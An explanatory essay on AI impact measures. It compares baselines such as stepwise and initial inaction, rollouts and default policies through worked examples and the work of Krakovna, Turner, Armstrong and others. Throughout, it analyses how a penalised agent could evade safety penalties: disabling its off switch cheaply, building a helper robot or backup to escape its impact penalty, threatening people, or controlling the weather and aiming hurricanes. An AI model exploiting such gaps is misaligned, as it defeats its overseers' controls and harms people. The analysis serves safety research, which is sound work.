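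Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a sepsis simulator, where treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital sooner. They took cases that had failed and looked for changes to a single action that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, at 0.6, close to 40% of such changes to the AI's actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. This effect shrank as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. The AI's effect on a patient can therefore come largely through the clinician's decisions, and the method can detect this.

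It needs a strong assumption to do so, because two causal models can fit the same data but imply different answers about what would have happened otherwise. The assumption, called *noise monotonicity*, treats chance as a number drawn for each event and requires a ranking of the possible results in which a higher draw never leads to a lower-ranked result. In a separate test where the experimenters knew the true causal model, using the wrong ranking could produce large errors. They didn't have the true model for sepsis, although the pattern held under five other rankings. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from the same problem, that the true causal model is rarely known in practice.

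### Splitting the whole effect

The same group went on to divide the total effect of an action. Write $Y(a, r)$ for the outcome when the action has physical effect $a$ and the agents respond with later choices $r$, and write $a_0$ and $r_0$ for what happens without the action. The split that Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use is then

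$$Y(a,r) - Y(a_0,r_0) = \underbrace{\big[Y(a_0,r) - Y(a_0,r_0)\big]}_{\text{through later choices}} + \underbrace{\big[Y(a,r) - Y(a_0,r)\big]}_{\text{the rest}}$$

In one simulated case, the patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37.4 came through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 44.6 through the patient's condition. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the 37.4 points between the clinician and the AI. It suggests that the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10 if nobody could expect the clinician to foresee the AI's responses.

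Both papers are about accountability after something has gone wrong, and neither proposes a penalty for training agents. But it is easy to see what would happen if a robot paid only for "the rest". Let each kind of damage count as 1:

| What happens | Through the person's choice | Charged to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes a vase within reach, and a person breaks it | 0 | 1 |
| The robot presses a harmless button, and a person responds by flooding the basement | 1 | 0 |
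| The robot threatens a person who is standing beside a vase, and they break it | 1 | 0 |

The robot receives the full penalty for an innocent push and no penalty for a threat. The result in the first row is wrong because the imagined person can't reach the vase, which is also why Turner's whole-plan comparison goes wrong.

The first row also depends on the formula's convention of changing people's choices first and the physical effect second. In the opposite order, all the damage to the vase would be attributed to the person, and the robot would receive no penalty. Averaging the two orders assigns half the damage to each, as the Shapley value does. The threat receives no penalty in either order.

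More recent work also studies how to assign credit. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures an agent's effect on the agents that act after it, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) works out how much each past action contributed to a reward.

### Harm instead of change

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, did design a penalty for agents to use when making decisions. It covers only changes that leave somebody worse off than they would have been if the agent had taken a stated *default action*. The expected harm of an action is

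$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U(\bar{y}) - U(y))\big]$$

where $y$ is the outcome of the action, $\bar{y}$ is what the default would have led to for the same person with the same luck, and $U$ is how good each outcome is for that person. The agent then maximises $U - \lambda h$.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would also have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it. If survival counts as 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

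An impact measure would also count the cures as changes, but this penalty does not. However, the designer must supply $U$, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary. The designer must also choose the default action, and that choice can change the answer.

Richens and colleagues can also restrict the comparison to chosen causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the total harm is zero. If the calculation leaves out the path through Eve's decision, Bob's loss counts as harm caused by Alice, which is the answer most people would want.

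But leaving out that path isn't always right. Consider two cases:

- Alice steals \$1 of Bob's \$2, which stops Eve from stealing both dollars.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't prevent it in any other way, shoots him so that he dies painlessly.

The two cases have the same causal model. If we score Bob's outcomes as 2 for unharmed, 1 for what Alice does and 0 for what Eve would have done, the total harm is 0 in both cases and the direct harm is 1 in both. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, to match the intuition that Alice harmed Bob only in the theft. They let whoever is asking decide which causal paths count. This supports Turner's suspicion that no neutral formula can separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, because the two cases are judged differently despite having the same causal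 facts.

They also suggest that an agent could give less weight to harm it causes through other agents than to harm it causes directly. In the coffee machine and wall examples, this weight is just another fraction of the damage, and no fraction gave the right result in both.

### Removing the gain from influencing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach that doesn't require dividing blame. They want to stop an agent from using what they call *delicate* parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, as a means to its ends. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part would turn out the way it would have under a default action, so changing that part can't raise the score.

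They present this as distinct from impact measures, because the agent tries neither to avoid influencing people nor to keep them as they are. But if we treat people's choices as the delicate part, the method gives the right result for both of our robots. In the first robot's calculation, nobody wants to rearrange the furniture, so leaving the room open scores 50 and locking it scores 45. In the second robot's calculation, the colleague never drills and the cable never goes in, so persuasion scores −2 and leaving the wall alone scores 0.

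Real people will still react to what the robot does, but the robot ignores their reactions. It would leave a vase beside a toddler if the toddler wouldn't have touched one by default. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and recommend the method only for things that are unlikely to be harmed by accident. The method also needs a good causal model, because experiments alone can't reveal these path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

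## What changes if the comparison restarts at every step?

An agent can also leave the past out of the comparison altogether. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, it compares the result of its latest action with the result of a no-op at the same moment. Whatever happened earlier, and whoever did it, is present on both sides and cancels out. If $T_\varnothing$ again turns a state into the next one when the agent does nothing, the baseline is

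$$s_t^{(t-1)} = T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$$

The initial inaction baseline applies $T_\varnothing$ repeatedly to the agent's starting state, so the imagined world diverges from the real one as the agent works. The stepwise version restarts from the current real state before each action.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* and described each choice of baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Comparing with the starting state assumes that the world is already right when the agent arrives. Comparing with inaction from the start assumes that the processes already under way would have led to a good result. The stepwise comparison assumes that people keep adjusting the world as the agent acts, so it leaves room for them to respond.

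### The sushi and the vase

In the restaurant with ten possible states, suppose the robot takes a step towards its errand. The dish moves one place along the belt, as it would have if the robot had stood still. All ten states are reachable in both cases, so there is no penalty. When the dish reaches the end of the belt, the customer eats it, as they would have if the robot had stood still for that step. Four states remain reachable in both cases. From the next step on, the comparison starts with the sushi already gone.

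The meal therefore never adds to the penalty, and the robot can't reduce the penalty by taking the dish away. More generally, in a world without chance, an agent that does nothing always gets a penalty of zero, because it is comparing one no-op with another.

The vase on the conveyor belt shows the advantage over the initial inaction baseline. The robot again earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, has 15 steps left afterwards, and spends 1 point of effort if it puts the vase back. It acts at the last moment, so the vase would have fallen if the robot had stood still for that step. The deviation measure adds 1 whenever the vase is safe in one world and broken in the other:

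1. When the robot saves the vase, the vase is safe in the actual world and broken after a no-op. The deviation is 1.
2. While the robot stands by afterwards, the vase is safe in both worlds. The deviation is 0 at each step.
3. If the robot puts the vase back, the vase breaks in the actual world but would have stayed safe after a no-op. The deviation is 1 again.

| $\beta$ | Save it and keep it safe | Save it and put it back | Leave it alone | What the robot does |
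|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.95 | 48.9 | 0 | Keeps the vase safe |
| 1 | 49 | 47 | 0 | Keeps the vase safe |
| 60 | −10 | −71 | 0 | Never touches it |

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot keeps the vase safe at any $\beta$ below 50, whereas the initial inaction baseline required $\beta$ below about 0.07. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to how many times the robot is penalised. The stepwise baseline penalises it only once, as it collects the reward, so putting the vase back afterwards can't reduce the penalty.

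The stepwise penalty is also easier to use in training because it depends only on the previous state and the latest action, as most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a reward does. The initial inaction baseline also requires the agent to know how many steps have passed since it began.

### Damage that comes later

Comparing one step at a time creates a new problem, because the measure can miss delayed effects. Suppose a robot drops a vase from a tower. Just after the robot lets go, the vase is in the air, whereas after a no-op it would still be in the robot's hand, but it is unbroken in both cases. From then on the vase falls whatever the robot does, so it would hit the ground even after a no-op. A measure that counts broken objects therefore shows no difference at any step, and the robot breaks the vase without penalty.

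Relative reachability would penalise the robot in this case, because the robot can't get an intact vase back once it has let go. But it misses a slower version, in which the robot puts a vase on the conveyor belt. The robot could still take the vase off again, so without discounting it has lost no options yet. It can then stand still until the vase falls off the end, and standing still is never penalised.

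Turner and colleagues found the same gap in an agent that can disable its own off switch. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the measure assigns 1 point to each step the agent could stay on. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch immediately is worth 10 points. Waiting is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The agent is therefore penalised for a difference of only 1, although a shutdown would have reduced the value to 0.

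This can be fixed by comparing two inaction rollouts, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the present moment. The vase breaks in the first rollout and survives in the second, so the robot is penalised when it drops the vase.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment. This is simple, but damage that appears after that moment doesn't count. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment and give distant moments less weight. For unreachability, the deviation becomes

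$$d = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_k\,\big(1 - R(u_k;\, v_k)\big), \qquad w_k = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^k$$

Here $u_k$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout that follows the action, and $v_k$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout that follows the no-op. $R$ measures how easily the agent could get from $u_k$ to $v_k$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

Suppose the robot puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $R$ be 1 if the robot could still get the vase back to safety and 0 otherwise.

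| Steps into the rollout | After the action | After the no-op | $R$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On the belt | Safe | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | On the belt | Safe | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 and later | Broken | Safe | 0 | 0.81 |

Only the last row adds to the deviation, which is $\gamma^2 = 0.81$. A vase that breaks $n$ steps later gives a deviation of $\gamma^n$.

That number matches how the agent discounts everything else in its future. If the robot instead smashed the vase with its own arm two steps from now, the deviation at that point would be 1, which the agent would discount to 0.81 today. The robot therefore gains nothing by using a slow method instead of a direct one. But slow damage can count for very little. At a discount factor of 0.9, a vase that breaks fifty steps from now gives a deviation of about 0.005. At 0.99 it gives about 0.6, so a designer who worries about slow harm needs a discount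 factor close to 1.

For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues first average how reachable each state is along each rollout, with the same weights:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_k\, R(u_k;\, x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_k\, R(v_k;\, x)$$

They then compare the two averages for each state $x$ and count the losses as before. If half of all states need an intact vase, putting it on the belt gives a relative reachability of about 0.4.

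Rollouts don't bring back the incentive to take the sushi, because the customer eats it in the rollout whether the agent has just taken a step towards the errand or a no-op.

### The open door and the red light

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues showed that rollouts still miss some delayed harm. In their example, a robot has to go to the shop and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house, so the robot should close the door behind it.

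Suppose the shopping is worth 50 points, closing the door subtracts 1 point for effort, and $\beta$ is 10. The vase breaks one step after the robot opens the door, and the trip then lasts another five steps. The measure counts only losses, and only those involving the vase.

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised when it opens the door, because in the rollout the vase breaks one step later. The deviation is 0.9, so the robot loses 9 points. At the next step, leaving the door open is the same as doing nothing, so it adds no penalty. The initial inaction baseline instead compares the robot with one that stayed at home behind a closed door, so the robot loses 10 points for a broken vase at each of the five remaining steps.

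| | Stepwise, with rollouts | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Go out and leave the door open | 41 | 0 |
| Go out and close the door | 40 | 49 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the robot loses the 9 points whether or not it goes on to close the door, so it saves a point of effort by leaving the door open. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because leaving the door open scores better than closing it at every weight, and once $\beta$ passes about 56 the robot stays at home. If the measure also counted gains, the robot would lose another 10 points for closing the door, because doing so would save a vase that was already going to break.

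Krakovna gave a second example, in which a car gets its reward at the far end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps rolling unless it brakes, and further along a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, it hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so it is penalised for the collision at that step. After that, the collision is part of the default outcome, so braking recovers none of the penalty and delays the car. A large enough $\beta$ will keep the car parked, but no value of $\beta$ will make it set off and then stop at the light. The initial inaction baseline compares the car with one that never left, so hitting the pedestrian counts as a difference and braking avoids that penalty.

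Lindner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that the agent never acts again. An agent considering a jump can't include its landing in the rollout, so the jump looks worse than it is. They suggest that the rollout after an action could follow the agent's current policy instead of inaction. A robot that planned to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But once the robot was outside, the new comparison would again be between leaving the door open and doing nothing, which have the same result, so it would save a point by dropping its plan. The suggestion seems to work only if the agent sticks to the plan used to calculate the penalty.

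### Krakovna's case for going back

Krakovna had recommended the stepwise baseline in the earlier work on relative reachability. She told AXRP that she had thought it clearly better because it prevented the robot from putting the rescued vase back. She changed her mind because of the door example, in which the baseline also removes the robot's reason to undo its own action by closing the door behind it.

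The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the start and relying on the task reward to keep the rescued vase safe. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had devised a case similar to the door, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and should clean up the plant's pollution.

Filan doubted that designers could write a task reward that covers everything worth keeping. If an AI invents something like the internet, the point is what people go on to do with it, and nobody could list all of that in advance. Krakovna wasn't sure designers could write such a reward either. She was confident that the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice but said she had no good answer as to which baseline was right.

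Clinginess gives a further reason to hesitate. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to suppress people's reactions to what it has done, and the stepwise baseline doesn't. The vase that a robot pushes within somebody's reach belongs in the same table as the door:

| What the robot did earlier | What undoing the result would mean | Stepwise gives a reason to undo it | Initial inaction gives a reason to undo it | What we want |
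|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved a vase from the belt | Putting it back | No | Yes | Keep the vase safe |
| Opened the front door | Closing it | No | Yes | Close the door |
| Pushed a vase within a person's reach | Holding the person back | No | Yes | Usually, leave the person alone |

In each row, the robot acts, something follows from the act, and the robot can still reverse it. A baseline sets only when the imagined agent stops acting, which doesn't differ between the three cases, so each baseline gives the same result in every row. A better task reward can correct the first row for the initial baseline, but not the third row, because the reward for moving a box has no term for what people then do with the vase.

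The better baseline therefore depends on where the agent works. A robot alone in a house has many doors to close and few people to obstruct, so the initial baseline seems better. In a busy office, people react to the robot all the time, so the stepwise baseline's failure to tidy up may be the smaller problem. This doesn't settle the choice for the car at the red light, which has both a process to stop and a person to leave alone.

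The initial baseline's dependence on the time step is a smaller problem. Krakovna suggested using a random state from the hypothetical history in which the agent does nothing as the baseline, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with a plan to do nothing.

Stuart Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) raises an objection that doesn't favour either side. It describes a robot that earns a reward for standing on a blue button. The robot's penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The direct route to the blue button is eight squares long but changes the robot's distance from the red one a good deal, while a route that changes it less takes forty-six squares. If the robot can first temporarily block its own ability to move towards the red button, it can take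 the direct route with almost no penalty.

An agent that gives something up to restrict its own later choices is *time-inconsistent*, which normally means that others can exploit it. Armstrong first criticised the stepwise baseline for this, then found that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines have the same flaw. Turner agreed and added that a little self-restriction may sometimes be what we want.

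### Why the future-task reward can't use it

The stepwise baseline protects the sushi customer only if the agent's score depends on the difference between the two worlds. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noticed this when he compared relative reachability with the reward for keeping later tasks achievable. Under that reward, the agent has to wait for an imaginary reference agent.

In a world without chance, and with every goal equally likely, the value of the later tasks is the reference agent's average reachability minus the real agent's shortfall:

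$$V(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g \in S} R(s'_t;\, g) \;-\; d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t)$$

Under the initial inaction baseline, the real agent can't affect the first term. Under the stepwise baseline, the reference agent starts from wherever the real agent was one step ago. The first term now depends on what the real agent has done, and the real agent can raise it. In the restaurant, without discounting:

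| | Reachable from the baseline | Shortfall | Value of later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has eaten | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The robot took the dish earlier | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |

The robot gains 0.6 at every step by taking the dish, before multiplying by the weight $\beta(1-\gamma)$. This is the same gap between the meal and the theft that the starting-state baseline produced. The proof that the future-task reward creates no interference incentive doesn't cover this case, because it requires a reference agent whose path is fixed in advance. Krakovna and colleagues' published method avoids the problem by using the initial baseline. A designer who switched to the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting would reintroduce the clinginess.

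Relative reachability on its own has no such first term. It is zero whenever the action and the no-op leave the same states reachable, regardless of how many there are.

### A second agent in the background

The stepwise baseline counts others' behaviour as part of the background, so the agent is not penalised for what they do. Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that this exemption also covers a second agent that the first one has built.

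Suppose a robot builds a second robot, switches it on and then does nothing. The second robot knocks down a wall to finish the job faster. The first robot's action at that step is a no-op, which is also the baseline action, so the wall comes down in both worlds and the penalty is zero. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong showed that without rollouts, this way of avoiding the penalty works for every deviation measure in a deterministic world. The first robot only has to make sure it can keep doing nothing, and the second can then pursue the task with no limit on its impact.

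The same cancellation protects the sushi customer. In both cases, someone other than the robot acts, and would have acted if the robot had stood still for that step. The formula does not account for the robot having built the helper. The robot can also avoid the penalty more reliably by building a helper than by threatening a colleague, since it can design the helper to want the right things.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the comparison world contains no second robot, so the fallen wall counts as a deviation at every step. Armstrong says this holds only if the deviation measure describes the world itself, as he and Levinstein did with their long list of quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka. A measure of what the agent can do raises separate difficulties.

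Krakovna replied that a second agent is a delayed effect like any other, and that a stepwise baseline without rollouts shouldn't be expected to detect it. With rollouts, the first robot predicts what will happen if it switches the second one on and then stands still, and compares this with what will happen if it leaves the second one off. The wall falls only in the first prediction, so the robot is penalised when it flips the switch. This works without the designer having to define what counts as an agent.

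Armstrong answered that a penalty for building the second agent isn't enough. It has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job in some safer way, since designers will set $\beta$ low enough for the robot to do something. A capable second agent can control its effects much more finely than the first could by ordinary means, so building it might be the option with the smallest penalty. Krakovna accepted that this comparison is the one that matters, and saw a reason why delegation might incur less penalty. With rollouts, an agent can be penalised repeatedly for routine corrections, such as turning the wheel to stay on the road, but only once for handing the work over.

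The two of them agreed that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the second robot does. But the first robot's penalty depends on a forecast. If the second robot later begins to do damage that the forecast left out, that damage is already part of what happens by default. The first robot then has no reason to switch the second one off, just as the shopping robot had no reason to close the door.

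## What exactly happens in the world where the agent does nothing?

Every inaction baseline needs a description of the world without the agent's actions. Doing nothing can mean that nobody ever switches the agent on, that the agent is on but chooses no-ops, or that it follows a sensible default policy.

Suppose a hospital buys a robot porter. Since a no-op amounts to switching the robot off for one step, its arm loses power and drops whatever it is holding. Its default policy is to do the usual round carefully. Which effects count against the robot then depends on the meaning of "nothing":

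| Effect | Never switched on | No-op | Usual round, done carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff gather to look at the robot | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| The robot drops a tray | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| The robot wears down the carpet | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |

The first column is the strictest, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose that version. But it assumes the hospital would have managed without a porter. If the hospital had bought a different robot instead, the carpet would have worn down anyway.

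### The AI that would have taken its place

As Armstrong and Levinstein noted, the comparison world may soon contain much the same AI, because its makers would try again. Arbital describes a related problem that Armstrong first pointed out. Two AIs have the same task and normally share the work, but if one does nothing, the other does all of it. Each AI works out that the world would be almost the same without it, so each expects a penalty close to zero, even though together they may change the world a great deal.

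Suppose the task does 40 points of damage. Subtracting the damage in the world without one AI from the damage in the real world gives 0 for each AI, because the other would have done the damage alone. In the vase example, subtraction had the opposite result. It assigned the full damage to both the machine and the person, because the vase broke only if the machine moved it and the person hit it. The Shapley value would assign 20 points to each AI, but the designers would have to list both AIs as players, and the second may not exist yet.

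An AI could also create this situation for itself. In Arbital's example, the AI builds a backup during its first task, and the two share the steps the AI would otherwise have carried out alone, so the backup adds no impact. When the second task arrives, the backup is ready to take over, and from then on neither AI expects to make a difference.

A delay before the makers try again doesn't remove the problem. If they would wait three months, the AI could build a device that does nothing until the fourth month. If the AI's successor would have built the same device, the device's effects appear in both worlds, so the AI gets no penalty for them.

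Defining inaction as a series of no-ops has the same weakness over long periods. If a robot porter stood still for a week, the hospital would send it back to the manufacturer and get another. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem over a single step, because nobody replaces a robot for missing one step. But an inaction rollout predicts what happens if the robot keeps doing nothing, so a long rollout will include the replacement too.

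### A car on a winding road

In a small simulated world, the designer can supply a no-op, an action that does nothing. Krakovna told AXRP that doing nothing is much less well defined in the real world, which may be an obstacle to using these impact measures there. Doing nothing can also be disastrous, even when it is well defined.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash, and the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash.

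How this affects the car's incentives depends on whether the measure counts only losses or all differences. Suppose a no-op at this bend wrecks the car at once, while steering round the bend and then doing nothing wrecks it five steps later. The measure adds 1 for a wrecked car and 1 for spilled coffee, and it compares rollouts using the earlier weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first five steps of a rollout have a total weight of $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 0.41.

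| What the car does at the bend | No-op baseline, only losses count | No-op baseline, all differences count | Baseline of following the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers smoothly | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Steers roughly and spills the coffee | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If only losses count, the penalty doesn't affect how the car drives. If all differences count, the penalty is lower for spilling the coffee than for keeping it in the cup, and lowest for crashing. The task reward may still outweigh the penalty and keep the car on the road.

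Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is usually safe for an agent like a cleaning robot but not for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step with letting go of the wheel. The initial inaction baseline is safe if the car starts in a garage, but it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, because the car in the comparison is already moving with nobody in control.

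### A sensible default

The last column of the table uses the remedy that Krakovna and colleagues suggest, in which the default is to follow the road. All three penalties are then what a designer would want. But this default is specific to cars, and Krakovna and colleagues expected such defaults to be difficult to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a policy they know is safe, but note that this takes a lot of time and isn't always possible. They think researchers must solve this problem before anyone uses impact measures for continuous control.

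In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy as the default instead and comparing the agent with it at every step, so that the baseline would reflect what normally happens. The agent would then depart from ordinary behaviour only when the gain outweighed the penalty.

A richer default also has a drawback, because the agent isn't penalised for anything the default policy would also have done. If the simple policy spills coffee on one bend in five, the agent can do the same without penalty. This also applies to interfering with people. Suppose a household robot's default policy, learned from its previous owners, is to lock the kitchen at night. Locking people out then doesn't formally count as interference, because the default policy would do it too, and the robot is penalised for leaving the door open.

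### What people expected

To explain what people mean when they say that something had an impact on them, Rohin Shah suggested comparing the agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. Suppose you are driving. The stepwise baseline measures other drivers' impact on you against a world in which they all fall unconscious at the wheel. That world is full of accidents and traffic jams, so every driver has a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. Measured against what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who does fall unconscious and cause an accident has a large one.

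Krakovna replied that the initial inaction baseline would compare each driver with one who never left the garage. Shah objected that it isn't clear when a person's inaction should begin, whereas a simulated task has a definite start. Shah also said that if nobody had left the garage, the roads would be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

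Krakovna also doubted that expectations avoid the difficulty. What people expected is itself a counterfactual, since somebody has to work out how the world would have gone if it had matched their expectations. Working this out requires a lot of information from people, which is subjective and hard to collect. People may also not have a single expectation. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming.

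Shah agreed that he saw no clear way to turn his suggestion into code, and he hadn't offered it as a way to prevent catastrophes. Using it as a penalty would have another weakness, which is that an agent can influence what people expect. If a robot takes the sushi every day for a month, the customer stops expecting to eat it, and the robot is no longer penalised for taking it.

Expectations fit the porter and the car better than no-ops do, because nobody expects a porter to drop its tray or a car to leave the road. Expectations are useful for checking whether a proposed default is reasonable, even if a designer can't compute a penalty from them.

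### What happens by default and what ought to happen

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should be allowed to contain a crash. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither its surroundings nor itself. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wanted the baseline to show what happens by default, even if that is bad.

Adam Shimi, a reader of Krakovna's post, suggested that the measure should perhaps evaluate the default as well, since the default is sometimes something we want and sometimes something terrible, such as the death of a pedestrian. Krakovna answered that saying what should happen usually requires human input for each new environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. She added that if nobody ever deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She thought the objection drew some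 of its force from the phrase "killing someone by not doing something", because "killing" implies responsibility in a way that "someone dying while you are doing nothing" does not.

This is a good defence of the baseline in which nobody switches the agent on. A penalty that counted every preventable death as the agent's doing would give it a reason to take charge of everybody's safety, which is clinginess on a large scale. The defence is weaker when the agent is already driving a car. People have stopped watching the road because the agent is driving, so a crash after a no-op would hardly have happened without it. In this case the no-op does not even describe what happens by default. Krakovna and colleagues left open how to choose a better no-op.

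### A visitor who sometimes knocks over a vase

Even after the designers have settled on a default, it can lead to different outcomes if the world contains chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent whose default is to stand still in a room. A visitor comes in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen when it does, and avoid breaking the vase itself the other 90% of the time.

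One way to handle chance is to average over the possible outcomes. The vase survives in 90% of the imagined worlds, so the baseline has an average of 0.9 intact vases. If only losses count, the agent's deviation is 0.9 when the vase is broken, whoever broke it. The alternative is to fix the random draw, so that the imagined visitor does what the real visitor would have done if the agent had done nothing.

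| | Average over outcomes | Same draw in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor is about to hit the vase, and the agent lets them | 0.9 | 0 |
| The visitor is about to hit the vase, and the agent stops them | 0 | 0 |
| The visitor is harmless, and the agent leaves the vase alone | 0 | 0 |
| The visitor is harmless, and the agent breaks the vase | 0.9 | 1 |

Under the average, the agent gains 0.9 for each unit of $\beta$ by seizing the visitor's arm, so clinginess returns even though the baseline is inaction. If the draw is fixed instead, the agent gains nothing by interfering and is still penalised in full for the damage it causes.

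Drawing a separate random outcome for the imagined world doesn't work either. Even if the agent stands still, the real vase and the imagined one end up in different states 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). As Armstrong observed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, when outcomes are random, the penalty partly measures how random the world is. If all differences count, the agent can reduce that part of the penalty by making the world less random. For example, if it locks the door to keep the visitor out, the two vases differ only 10% of the time.

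The agent could also compare the probability of each outcome given its action with the probability if it did nothing, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. Standing still then incurs no penalty, because the vase has a 10% chance of breaking in both cases. But if the description of the world covers only the vase, the agent could also avoid a penalty by stopping every visitor and breaking the vase itself 10% of the time.

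Fixing the draw is therefore the best of these options, and it is feasible in a simulator. A simulated world gets its chance events from a *random seed*, a number that determines the whole sequence of draws, so the designer can run the world again with the same seed and an idle agent. Krakovna and colleagues suggest applying their test for an interference incentive in this way, to one seed at a time. But if the agent's action uses up an extra random number, every later event gets a different draw, and the visitor may behave differently even if the action had no other effect on them.

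Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun the afternoon with the same visitor and an idle robot. The agent would have to infer from what it sees whether this visitor was going to hit the vase. Two causal models can fit the same data and still disagree about that kind of claim. Krakovna told AXRP that the solution wasn't very satisfying.

### When every action changes the weather

The agent doesn't affect the draw in the visitor example, but in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow into large ones, it affects nearly every draw. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather enough to delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born.

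This undermines the reason that inaction baselines prevent clinginess. The robot had no reason to stop the sushi customer because the meal took place in both worlds. Suppose the robot's first step slightly disturbs the air, and weeks later the rain falls on a different day. Anna eats the sushi in the imagined world, but in the real world she stays at home because of the rain and Ben eats it. Under the initial inaction baseline, a measure that tracks who ate what counts both Ben's meal and Anna's missing one as deviations. The robot can reduce its penalty by sending Ben away and fetching Anna.

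Strictly speaking, the robot is offsetting, since it is undoing its own effects. But the robot partly causes almost everything that happens after its first step, so undoing its effects means managing what everyone else does.

Daniel Filan has collected test cases for impact measures. Two of them involve an AI that must cool a data centre on a planet with chaotic weather. In one, the AI can do nothing, cool the centre normally or start an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. Ordinary cooling and the ice age rearrange the molecules in the air by the same amount. In the other, ordinary cooling moves some hurricanes to uninhabited land of little value. The AI could instead send hurricanes to industrial countries to stop their greenhouse gas emissions, without changing the total number of hurricanes much.

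Suppose cooling the centre earns 50 points and any use of the cooling system moves ten hurricanes. The deviation measure adds a penalty of 1 for each hurricane that strikes somewhere new. Aiming the hurricanes saves 5 points in cooling. The AI can also give up 8 points to control the weather so that every hurricane strikes where it would have struck anyway.

| Plan | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
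| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cool the centre normally | 40 | 30 |
| Aim the hurricanes at industrial countries | 45 | 35 |
| Cool the centre and control the weather | 42 | 42 |

No weight makes ordinary cooling the best plan, because aiming the hurricanes always scores 5 points more. With a low weight, the AI treats the disturbance as unavoidable and uses it, while a higher weight leads it to take control of the weather.

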